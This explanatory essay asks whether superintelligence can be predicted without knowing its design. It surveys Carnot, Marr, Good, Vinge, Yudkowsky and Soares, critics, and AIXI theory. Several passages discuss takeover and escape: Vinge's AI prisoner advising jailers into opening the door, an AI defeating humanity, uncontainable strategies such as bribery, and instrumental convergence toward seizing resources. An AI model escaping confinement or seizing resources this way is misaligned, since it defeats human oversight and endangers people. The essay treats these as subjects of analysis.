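# Can superintelligence be predicted without knowing how it works?

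## What the dispute is about

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms humans, including large groups of experts, at nearly every cognitive task. Since the middle of the twentieth century, scientists and philosophers have variously predicted that it will come soon or never, that it will improve itself at enormous speed, and that it will seek power or do as it is told. Nobody has built one, so nobody can check these predictions against a real system, and the people who make them disagree about what else could support them. Some reason from features that any very capable machine would share, however it worked inside. Others reply that a prediction is worth little unless it rests on the actual algorithms or on a measured trend.

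How much better than humans a system must be to count as superintelligent is partly a matter of choice. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a demanding standard in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. The system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in a tenth of the time or less. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, does not qualify because it is superhuman in only one domain. They think today's general models already exceed people in many respects but are not yet general enough.

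An algorithm is an exact step-by-step procedure, such as the school method of adding two numbers column by column and carrying. Search means finding a good option by examining candidates from a large set, as a chess program does when it plays through possible continuations before choosing a move. A heuristic is a rule for finding good answers while examining only a small part of the possibilities, usually without a guarantee of success. For example, a chess program that ignores any line in which it loses its queen has far fewer lines to examine, but sometimes misses a winning sacrifice. An abstraction keeps some features of a system and drops the rest, so that one rule covers many cases. Temperature and pressure, for instance, describe a gas without giving the position of any molecule. Design knowledge is knowledge of a system's inner workings, including its algorithms, training and hardware.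 Someone who knows that a chess program looks exactly six moves ahead can use that knowledge to set a trap that takes effect on the seventh move.

### A prediction that holds for every design

The chess trap shows why design knowledge is useful, but heat engines show how much can be predicted without it. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* whether the work obtainable from heat had a limit, and whether air or alcohol vapour might do better than steam. He wanted principles that would cover "all imaginable heat-engines", whatever substance they used and however they used it.

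A heat engine produces work as heat passes through it from a hot body to a cold one. Carnot imagined an ideal engine that could also run in reverse, using work from outside to move heat from the cold body back to the hot one. If another engine got more work from the same heat, part of its output could drive the ideal engine in reverse and return all the heat to the hot body. The rest would be work from nothing, and the two engines could go on producing it forever. Carnot took perpetual motion to be impossible, so no engine can get more work from the same heat than the ideal one, and the maximum depends only on the two temperatures.

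Carnot did not know how the maximum varied with those temperatures. Later physicists, using a scale that starts at absolute zero, found the formula:

maximum efficiency = 1 − Tc/Th

Th and Tc are the temperatures of the hot and cold sides, in kelvin. For an engine working between 600 K and 300 K, the limit is 1 − 300/600, or 50%, so at most half the heat the engine draws from the hot side can become work. The same limit applies whether the engine uses steam, air, or a metal bar that expands and contracts, and it also applies to engines that nobody has thought of yet.

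Carnot wrongly believed that heat was a substance whose quantity never changed. Physicists had to repair his proof, but the limit he derived still held. The derivation relied partly on experience, because Carnot defended his premise that perpetual motion is impossible in part by noting that every attempt to build such a machine had failed. A design-independent argument, meaning one intended to hold for any system whatever its inner workings, is only as good as the general fact it starts from. A large part of the dispute is about whether anything comparably solid is known about intelligence.

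The limit, 1 − Tc/Th, also leaves out most of what an engine builder would want to know, including how efficient a particular engine will be and how to build a boiler or a condenser. The best engines Carnot knew of, which drained the tin and copper mines of Cornwall, delivered about a twentieth of the maximum he estimated for the coal they burned. An old engine at Chaillot in France delivered about a ninth of what the Cornish engines did. The same limit applied to both, and the difference came entirely from how they were built.

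Carnot's formula for the maximum efficiency of a heat engine can't be used to predict when engines will be built. Thomas Savery, Thomas Newcomen and James Watt built working engines before there was a theory of them, and Carnot complained that people were still trying to improve them "almost by chance". Someone who had the formula in 1690 could have ruled out every scheme for a 60% efficient engine running between 600 K and 300 K, but could not have worked out that steam would be pumping English mines a generation later.

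### Three levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr supplied useful terms for sorting predictions of this kind. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that studying only feathers will not explain flight, because the feathers make sense only after one understands aerodynamics.

Marr's main illustration is a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the machine computes and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods should not change the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles. Buying an item and returning it should leave the customer where they began. These conditions define addition, so a person can work out what the register must do without opening it. The middle level is the algorithm and the notation it works on, such as decimal digits added from the right with carrying.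 The bottom level is the hardware. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors, and two programmers once used Tinkertoy, a children's construction set, to build a machine that played noughts and crosses.

Marr held that the levels are coupled "only loosely". Many algorithms will do the same job, and many kinds of hardware will run the same algorithm. This makes prediction from the top level possible. Anyone can predict that a working register will show 7 for purchases of 3 and 4. Predicting how much longer it will take to add twenty-digit numbers requires knowing the algorithm, and predicting its electricity use requires knowing the hardware.

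Knowing what a system does when it works is a poor guide to how it will fail, which matters for machines that people may have to rely on. Marr observed that different algorithms for the same task tend to fail in very different ways when they are pushed to their limits or given too little information. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed two algorithms by which the brain might match the images from the two eyes. Both had the same theory of the task, so it took experiments on human perception to rule out the first and favour the second.

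The scheme is also harder to apply to superintelligence. The top level of a cash register, meaning what it computes and for what purpose, is known in advance because a shop ordered a machine that adds. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and what it would compute and for what purpose is part of the question. A prediction can start from the top level only if something determines that level, and people disagree about whether great competence is enough to determine it.

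### Five questions that run together

People arguing about superintelligence often shift from one question to another, and a good answer to one then makes a weak answer to the next seem more credible. There are at least five questions to keep separate.

- Is superintelligence possible? A yes requires only that no law of nature stands in the way. It implies nothing about cost or effort.
- What could it achieve? This resembles Carnot's question, since the answer depends partly on physics and on how hard the problems themselves are. Genewein and colleagues insist that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.
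- What would it aim at? A machine able to win any game of chess might be trying to win, to lose politely, or to do something that has no connection with chess.
- How fast would it improve? A machine that can do AI research might speed up the making of its successors a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how quickly the research gets harder.
- When would it arrive? This depends on money, hardware, ideas and politics, and a proof that something is possible contains none of these.

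The answers can come in almost any combination. Someone may think superintelligence is possible but centuries away, or that it is near but will improve slowly once it exists. Genewein and colleagues make one of these distinctions, between how intelligent a machine can become in principle and how quickly machines will get there. They address the first question partly with mathematical theory and the second with growth rates and the returns to research, which suggests that the two questions need different kinds of evidence.

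### Good and Vinge

The questions have been mixed together since the subject began. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the classic design-independent argument. Irving John Good, a British statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument stays at Marr's top level because it relies only on the definition and doesn't specify a circuit or program.

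Good's definition implies that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, but not that an explosion would follow. For that, each round of improvement must also come quickly and not be much harder than the one before. Elsewhere Good relied on an assumption about how machines work: if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the cost would probably be enough for ultraintelligence. This assumption about how ability grows with expense may hold for only some designs.

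Good also guessed at the design of the first ultraintelligent machine. The brain does far more in parallel than any computer of the day did, so Good thought the machine would probably be highly parallel too, with a very large artificial neural network that learned from reward and punishment somewhat as a child does. Good declined to guess what later machines, designed by other machines, would be like. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, as Good forecast, and developers use reinforcement as part of their training. Good's suggestion that tiny radio transmitters might connect the neurons has not come true.

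Good's predicted dates for an ultraintelligent machine were wrong. Good (1962) suggested 1978, "for what it is worth", and in his 1965 paper he judged it more likely than not that such a machine would exist by the end of the century. These errors are not evidence against his argument about machines designing machines, because the dates did not follow from it.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up Good's argument and drew a more radical conclusion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as a point "where our models must be discarded". He wrote that science-fiction writers had met the problem first. When they extrapolated technology carefully, they ran into "an opaque wall across the future", beyond which they could no longer write a believable story. Greater intelligence, on this view, may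 differ from ours in kind as well as in speed. Vinge suggested that a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a single human insight, and people may be just as unable to reach the insights of a greater intelligence.

Yet the same essay is full of predictions. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this on the steady improvement of computer hardware, without a theory of how a mind works. He acknowledged that this basis was fragile, because if single neurons do far more computing than most researchers supposed, the computers of the early 1990s might have fallen short of a brain's computing power by a factor of ten billion, and the event might never come. Fisher and Severini (2025) report in *Making AI Inevitable* that in his earlier essay, from 1983, Vinge thought the technical route to superhuman intelligence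 could not yet be predicted and was "not important".

Vinge also argued that people could not keep a superintelligent machine confined. He compared it to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with helpful advice that happened to open the door. This argument depends only on the machine's speed. So even Vinge, who thought people could not foresee what the world would be like after superintelligence, predicted roughly when it would arrive and that people would fail to contain it.

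In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson published *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a collection of comments from thirteen people with Vinge's response. One objection in the exchange was that if nothing at all can be known about the world after superintelligence, nobody has a reason to prefer one way of bringing it about to another. Few writers on the subject accept that conclusion, and those who reject it need to explain what can be known and how.

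### Four views

The political scientists Fisher and Severini think that disputes over AI's future depend less on technical facts than on beliefs about history and how technology changes. They also think that a detailed understanding of current AI is not enough to describe a later, more general system with any certainty. That may be right, but it leaves open what would be a better basis for prediction. There are four main answers.

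One view is that competence alone supports predictions. A beginner playing a grandmaster cannot guess the moves but can be fairly sure of the result, a state now called Vingean uncertainty. A second approach is to look for mathematical limits that bind every possible machine, as Carnot did for heat engines. Its central object is universal AI, an ideal agent that theorists can define exactly but no computer could run. A third view is that the facts people most want, such as what a system will pursue and how it will fail, depend on its algorithms and training, so predictions made without design knowledge are either empty or unreliable. A fourth approach is trend extrapolation, which extends measured series, such as computing power or test scores, into future years without a theory of any design.

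## Predicting results from competence alone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, think that as an agent gets better at reaching its goals, its results become easier to predict, even though its moves become harder to predict. This general premise underlies the argument of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. The argument also needs other premises, including one about what goals the machine would have.

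The two authors divide intelligence into prediction and steering. A driver is predicting when she expects a traffic light to turn yellow, and steering when she finds a series of turns that ends at the airport. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, compares intelligence with engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but all turn another kind of energy into motion. Likewise, anything that predicts or steers well does the work of intelligence, whether it is a brain, a stock market or the chess program Stockfish. So the two authors intend their claim to hold for any design, as Carnot intended his to hold for any heat engine.

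### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

Chess is their main example, and it comes with numbers. Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected result of a game. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A gap of 100 points raises the stronger player's expected score to only 0.64, which is a weak basis for prediction. At 400 points the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and at 800 points 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

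*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives Stockfish a rating of 3700, compared with a human record of 2882. With that 818-point gap, the best human player on record could expect to score about one point in a hundred games, perhaps from two draws. The same post argues that Stockfish doesn't understand every kind of position better than every human. It still wins, so an agent can win predictably without being better in every respect.

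None of this helps the human player predict Stockfish's next move. The skill gap that makes the result easy to predict is also the reason the moves are hard to predict. Anyone who could reliably predict them could also play them, and would be as strong as Stockfish. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, makes this point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

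Yudkowsky had earlier asked what it means to believe that someone is a better player if the belief doesn't help predict any move. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for either man, the best one he could find himself. Yet he expects Kasparov to win, and he could be wrong, because a vast number of possible final positions are draws or wins for Mr. G.

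This looks like a contradiction, since the result of a game follows entirely from its moves. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, also in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an observer can know the rules of chess without knowing all their consequences. The rules determine which positions are winning, but neither humans nor Stockfish can work through every possible game. A surprising move by a stronger player is therefore evidence that the observer missed some of those consequences, and the position is probably better for that player than it looked.

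Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each legal move in every position that Deep Blue faces, perhaps 30% to a knight move and 5% to a rook move. A second player then chooses moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The observer has the same forecast for each player's next move but expects very different results from the game. If the 5% move is played, Deep Blue probably chose it for an advantage the observer missed, whereas the random player has probably blundered. Beliefs about the result are not simply the sum of beliefs about the moves, so an observer can consistently be unsure what Deep Blue will play and confident that it will win, as in Vingean uncertainty.

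*Belief in Intelligence* gives a familiar example of predicting a result from competence. A friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but he can predict that it will end up at the airport, even without knowing where the trip began. He only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city, and plans well enough to get him there.

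One reader found this unsurprising because control systems all work this way. Anyone can predict the temperature of a room whose thermostat is set to 20°C, but nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat's actions vary because it selects them to produce the result. Another reader suggested that a pinball is just as predictable, since it always ends up in the hole at the bottom. A third replied that someone who knew the odds of each bounce could calculate where the pinball would end up, but someone who knew the odds of each of Kasparov's moves could not tell who would win without also knowing that Kasparov is trying to win.

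The thermostat example makes the inference look more ordinary and therefore more secure. People trust a thermostat because they know how it works, and the reader who raised the example trusted Kasparov because of his record against ordinary masters. Nobody can have a record of a superintelligence's results before the first one exists.

### Hitting a small target

Yudkowsky has a more exact account of what steering achieves. He treats intelligence as a form of optimisation, meaning any process that brings about outcomes high on some ranking of preferences. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes counting all the possible outcomes, then counting those at least as good as the one the agent achieved. If there are N outcomes in all and n that are at least as good, then

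optimisation power = log2(N/n) bits

An agent that gets the second best of eight outcomes has achieved log2(8/2), or 2 bits. Suppose the drive to the airport passes ten junctions with three choices at each, and only one of the 59,049 possible routes ends at the airport. A driver who arrives has achieved nearly 16 bits. Hitting a target that random choice would hit once in a million tries takes about 20 bits.

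The measure makes Vingean uncertainty precise. An observer who knows an agent's preferences, and knows that it can achieve 20 bits, can predict that the outcome will be in the millionth of possibilities that the agent ranks highest. The observer doesn't need to know which of those outcomes it will be or how the agent will reach it.

The observer does need to know how the mind ranks outcomes. If thirty coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, an observer can always suppose that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky rules this out by requiring that the account of the supposed mind predict more than the evidence used to infer its preferences and power. If a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is a simpler description than one in which the coin wants to. By the same test, "a superintelligence will get what it wants" predicts nothing until someone has found out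 what it wants by some means other than observing the outcome.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several versions of the measure and finds none satisfactory. Yudkowsky's version uses only the order of preferences, so the second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. It also depends on what would have happened without the agent, which is hard to specify outside a game. A reader of the 2023 post imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best world the presser can conceive of and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the first scores far more bits. Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate exact figures for most real problems. The measure defines extreme competence in a machine, but it doesn't provide a way to find out how competent a given machine will be.

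### Options that nobody can list

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind. People cannot make such an agent safe by thinking of everything it might do and blocking the dangerous options. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice on the board because it will find moves the novice never considered. The same program is easy to contain off the board, where the novice knows, for example, that it will not knock over the table.

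Superior intelligence gives no advantage in a small enough domain. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because that person plays perfectly too. Yudkowsky adds that every game takes place inside the real world, where a player may have options that the rules don't mention. For example, a machine that could turn its circuits into a radio transmitter and reach the internet might offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

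A stronger form of uncontainability arises when the agent knows facts that people don't. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house might have understood a plan to run river water over the walls, but would not have recognised a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution. People in that position cannot list the agent's options or judge an option when they see it.

However, surprising people is not enough to show that an agent is superior. Yudkowsky notes that a program may surprise people by searching a part of the possibilities that they handle badly, yet be less competent than they are overall. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that some problems leave little room for superior thinking. If a problem has only one good solution, and the alternatives are all equally bad and give no clue to it, an advanced agent may do no better than a human.

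### Hard calls and easy calls

*Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, the introduction to the 2025 book, extends the idea to forecasting in general. A hard call depends on details that small changes could alter, while an easy call predicts where things will end up whatever the details are. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of its examples. Nobody knows which numbers a lottery player will choose or which will come up, but the ticket will almost certainly lose. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but the ice will melt. In much of physics, the book's authors write, "we know where almost all paths lead".

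In *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler lists what the book treats as hard calls: when superintelligence will arrive, whether it will require a new kind of AI, and by what steps it would defeat humanity. Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call". The results include two predictions that someone could have made decades ago: in 1975, that future chess programs would not throw away their queens, and in 2006, that a superintelligence would be able to predict how certain proteins fold. They also include the predictions that people will eventually do what physics allows, that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, and that it would leave no survivors. The authors also mention a call that failed. In 1972 anyone would have predicted that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die when her plane broke apart in the air, but she survived.

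These easy calls have different kinds of support. Ice melts in a glass of hot water because almost every arrangement of the molecules has no ice in it, and a lottery ticket loses because almost every ticket does, so both can be predicted by counting the possibilities. Counting would give the wrong answer for the drive to the airport, because nearly all routes lead somewhere else. We expect the car to arrive because we know that the driver wants to get there and is able to. Quirk complains that the comparison with physics makes the book's forecasts seem almost as certain as natural law. The complaint is fair for forecasts of what a superintelligence would do, because they too depend on purpose and ability. The evidence for predictions of this kind also varies, since Stockfish has a long record against people and no machine has a record of defeating humanity.

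### From chess to a lottery, the weather and a war

The chess inference depends on a known goal, a domain in which skill decides the result, and a skill gap large enough to outweigh everything else. These conditions are easy to overlook because chess meets all of them so well.

Predicting a machine's results from its competence requires knowing its goal, because a machine able to win any game of chess might be trying to lose. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that skill does not determine the goal. They say that minds that predict well tend to converge on the same predictions, because there is only one reality to check them against, but that minds skilled at steering events can aim for different outcomes. They give the example of two generals on opposite sides of a war, who may be equally skilled. An observer who does not know which side a general serves cannot use that skill to predict who will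 hold a city they are fighting over.

In a lottery the goal is clear and the gap in skill can be any size, but skill has no effect on the draw, so a superintelligence with one ticket in a fair lottery has the same chance as anyone else. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* arranged games on a scale, with fair roulette at one end, blackjack a little further along because good play helps slightly, and chess and Go at the other end. Predictions from competence are stronger for games nearer the chess end. Where a real activity falls on the scale may depend on where its boundaries are. A machine that could bribe an official or tamper with the draw would no longer be playing a game of chance, just as the machine with the radio was no longer playing noughts and crosses.

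Weather is a harder case because skill helps only with short-range forecasts. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small measurement errors grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, report that after about ten days detailed forecasts do worse than a guess from the historical record for that place. If errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about twenty days, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. Some of the uncertainty is physical, and no intelligence could remove it. Heninger and Johnson conclude that an agent that cannot predict a system also benefits much less from planning around it, though they allow that a superintelligence might be better than people at predicting the statistics of chaotic systems.

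The step from prediction to planning is open to dispute. *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that chaos limits a player's skill because nobody can plan around bounces they can't foresee. A reader objected that the calculation concerned a ball with no player and did not establish a limit for someone using the flippers. A thermostat supports this objection, since it can keep a room at 20°C through weather that no one could have forecast a month earlier by repeatedly measuring and correcting the temperature. Chaos prevents an agent from planning everything in advance, but it is much less of an obstacle if the agent can observe and adjust quickly and strongly enough.

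Skill clearly matters in war, but so do numbers, weapons and factories. Chess allows a rough test of how large a material disadvantage a given gap in skill can offset, because the stronger side can start with fewer pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal describes playing the chess engine Stockfish after removing its queen. titotal is an amateur who, by the Elo formula, would have about a one in 24,000 chance against the world's top player in an even game. By the usual piece values, Stockfish began with 30 points against titotal's 39. titotal avoided complications and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. With the bishops and knights gone, the count would be 18 against 27, so titotal's advantage would grow from 30% to 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with. Stockfish took several pawns and pieces by trickery, but titotal won the game.

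The stronger side can sometimes win despite a handicap. In 2020 the chess program Komodo gave Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best human players, a two-pawn head start and still won. Stockfish's developers do not prepare it for games without a queen, so titotal's result probably understates what skill could do from that position, and there is now a program designed to play with missing pieces. But the experiment does refute the idea that a large enough gap in ability guarantees a win from any starting point. We have to measure how large a disadvantage skill can overcome, and chess players can do that in chess. Arbital suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might defeat the world's combined armed forces if it had a protein-making machine and a 72-hour head start, but nobody has comparable measurements for that contest.

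Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army, or to the Aztecs facing guns. Anyone could predict who would win these battles without knowing how they would unfold. But the horsemen of 1825 were presumably no less intelligent than soldiers today. They would lose because the other side has two more centuries of technology. The comparison applies to AI only if a superintelligence could quickly produce a similar lead by itself. That depends on how fast research can go, and the outcome of the battle is no evidence about that.

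### A world without a rulebook

Critics think chess is a misleading guide to the world at large, and Barak and Edelman develop this view most fully in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They expect AI to surpass people in many fields, including software engineering and parts of science, but doubt that it would gain a similar advantage in long-range strategy, where results depend on many unpredictable people over many years. Elaborate plans of moves and counter-moves work in chess because the rules never change and nothing happens by accident. In a chaotic world, they argue, such plans soon stop being useful, and beyond some point a cleverer strategist does no better than one who follows sensible rules of thumb.

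They also point out that humans in a real conflict would use every tool they had, including AI systems built for limited tasks such as writing code, whereas a chess player may not consult an engine during a game. The relevant gap is therefore between a machine with long-term goals and humans with capable machines of their own, which may be much smaller than the gap between that machine and a person alone.

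Barak and Edelman support their view of strategy with test scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Male chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and male doctors about 1.2, though the executives earned three times as much. If running a large organisation depended mainly on the abilities these tests measure, we would expect the executives to score higher than the doctors. The figures suggest that leadership also requires other things, but they are weak evidence about a superintelligence because they cover only a narrow range of human ability.

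A related criticism is that "intelligence" can mean either skill at thinking or the ability to get what one wants. When Yudkowsky first proposed measuring optimisation in bits, a reader remarked that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is *efficient* optimisation across many domains, so a result bought with enormous resources counts for less. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, criticises looser definitions, arguing that if intelligence were the ability to achieve one's goals in a wide variety of domains, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. The confusion matters here because "a sufficiently intelligent machine will get what it wants" is true by definition if intelligence means getting what one wants. If it means skill at thinking, the statement could be false and needs evidence.

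*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) applies the distinction to the book. Better security at AI companies and biological laboratories would make it harder for a hostile system to copy itself or start a pandemic. By then there could be billions of other capable AI agents, some of them on the side of humans. Inventing new weapons might also take a long time, especially for a machine only moderately better than people. The size of the gap matters here too, because a 100-point advantage in chess leaves the result of a single game in doubt, and the first machines to surpass humans may have a lead closer to that than to Stockfish's 818 points.

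Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would be worse off than the weaker player in a chess game, who at least knows every legal move. Nobody knows all the laws of nature or everything they permit, so the more capable side can use technology "that we didn't understand was allowed by the rules". According to Kraus, they answer objections about chaos and slow experiments by saying that a superintelligence would extract more from existing data, build its technology with wide margins for error, and use its first experiments to make faster laboratories. They also doubt that other AI systems would protect people, since people would not know how to steer those systems either.

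The reply counts against the idea that messiness favours the defender, since whoever learns unknown rules first does gain an advantage. But when the rules are unknown, we can't measure the size of that advantage as we can with Elo ratings, and the confident prediction that humanity would lose depends on the advantage being very large.

The unknown goal is a harder problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that smarter AIs are more likely to reach "whatever destination they were steering toward", but this predicts a particular outcome only if the destination is known. Stockfish's goal is known because people built it to win at chess. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know what a superintelligence's goal would be. They argue instead that a great many goals would lead a machine to take the resources people live on, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Some of their critics reply that people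 could discover a system's goal only by knowing its algorithms and training. If neither approach works, we can predict from a machine's competence that it will achieve its goal, but we cannot predict what that goal will be.

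## Setting limits from theory

Another way to predict without design knowledge is to work out what no machine could do, whatever its goal. Genewein and colleagues give the fullest recent statement of this approach. Theorists can set an upper bound on superintelligence by finding the best that any intelligent system could do. Forecasters can also extend the trends of today's systems, but superintelligence may be very different from anything those trends suggest. Genewein and colleagues use universal AI as their upper bound, in the form of AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter first defined in 2000.

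### An agent that considers every computable world

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent takes actions, and the environment returns observations and rewards, which are numbers that measure how well the agent is doing. In one of the paper's examples, the agent is a player who guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and the environment is the coins and the payout of a dollar for a correct guess. The rewards define the goal, so the theory covers a huge variety of goals but can't be used to predict which one a machine would have.

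The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. AIXI begins with every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance, and gives each a starting weight:

weight = 2^(−K)

K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. K is small for a string of a trillion zeros, which a short loop can print, and large for a long random string, which no much shorter program can print. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits starts with 1/1,024 as much weight.

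This is a numerical version of Occam's razor, the rule that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Intelligence tests rely on it too. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58.

As observations come in, AIXI raises the weights of environments that predicted them well and lowers the rest. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the environments using these weights.

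Suppose the coin game has only two possible environments, one where both coins are fair and one where both always land heads. The program for the second is three bits longer, so that environment starts with an eighth of the weight of the first, which makes the probabilities 8/9 and 1/9. A guess of one head wins with probability 8/9 × 1/2, or about 0.44, and a guess of two heads with probability 8/9 × 1/4 + 1/9, or about 0.33. The agent guesses one head, and two come up. Fair coins do this a quarter of the time and the trick coins always do it, so the probabilities change to 2/3 and 1/3. A guess of one head now wins with probability 1/3 and a guess of two heads with probability 1/2, so the agent switches to guessing two.

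AIXI also plans ahead. Legg and Hutter describe a playground where resting at the bottom of a slide earns a small reward, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down earns much more than resting. An agent that looks only at the next reward never climbs, but AIXI does because it adds up the rewards over whole sequences of actions.

The same weights give a score for any agent, now known as the Legg-Hutter score:

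score = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Deep Blue scores very low because it does well only at chess, which has a small weight. A crude program that records which action earned the most reward after each observation scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. AIXI has the highest possible score because it chooses its actions to maximise this sum.

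### What the ceiling covers

AIXI is optimal only on average, and other agents can beat it in particular environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn. A player gets the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. After twelve notes any sensible player will keep saying yes, but this questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. AIXI would presumably say yes and be shot, while someone not smart enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive.

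This makes AIXI's score a weaker limit than Carnot's, which applies to each heat engine separately. Genewein and colleagues accept that a specialised system, such as a large neural network, may outperform AIXI on a given set of tests. AIXI is sure to do better only as the tests broaden towards all computable tasks, and only if it has the same training data. Nobody can work out from AIXI's score how well a superintelligence could play chess or design drugs.

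The theory has a firmer result about learning. AIXI makes its predictions by Solomonoff induction, a method the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. If a program generates a sequence of 0s and 1s without randomness, the method's number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's K. On average over all computable sequences, no other method learns from less data. But this limit doesn't rule out very fast learning. If a short program captures the laws behind a phenomenon, Solomonoff induction makes few mistakes before its predictions become reliable.

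All of this assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the world. Legg and Hutter argue that no known law of physics is incomputable, and that quantum computers can be faster than ordinary ones but can compute only what ordinary ones can. Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may depend on incomputable physics, but there is no experimental evidence of incomputable physical processes.

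The preference for simple worlds is easier to dispute. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the idea of judging intelligence by performance across many environments, but see no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Legg and Hutter argue that equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments. This shows that the weights must be unequal, but not that simpler environments should get more weight.

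### Objections and repairs

Nobody can run AIXI. No program can calculate K in every case, and even if one could, the sums over all possible futures would be impossibly long. Still, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that ordinary programs can come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes, because a program could store a table of AIXI's early moves, and rewards in the distant future add very little to the score. The proof shows that such a program exists, but writing it would require knowing AIXI's moves first. Theorists also have general algorithms that get closer to AIXI with more computing power, but in their brute-force form, the power they need grows very rapidly for each steady gain in intelligence.

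AIXI is also not part of the world it reasons about. It considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses contains AIXI or another agent like it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such agents must also predict one another, which could lead to an endless regress of predictions about predictions. To avoid this, the paper uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about machines that can consult the same device.

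The repair changes what the ideal agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In classical game theory, the rational choice is to betray, even when the players are identical copies of one program. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, so it cooperates. The theory can now cover a world with several superintelligences, but its predictions about their behaviour depend on which ideal the theorists adopt.

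A more damaging objection is that K depends on the programming language used to measure it, which theorists call the reference machine. A language with a single command for printing the digits of pi would make pi look extremely simple. This hardly matters for prediction in the long run, because changing the language changes K by at most a constant. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another through an interpreter of fixed length.

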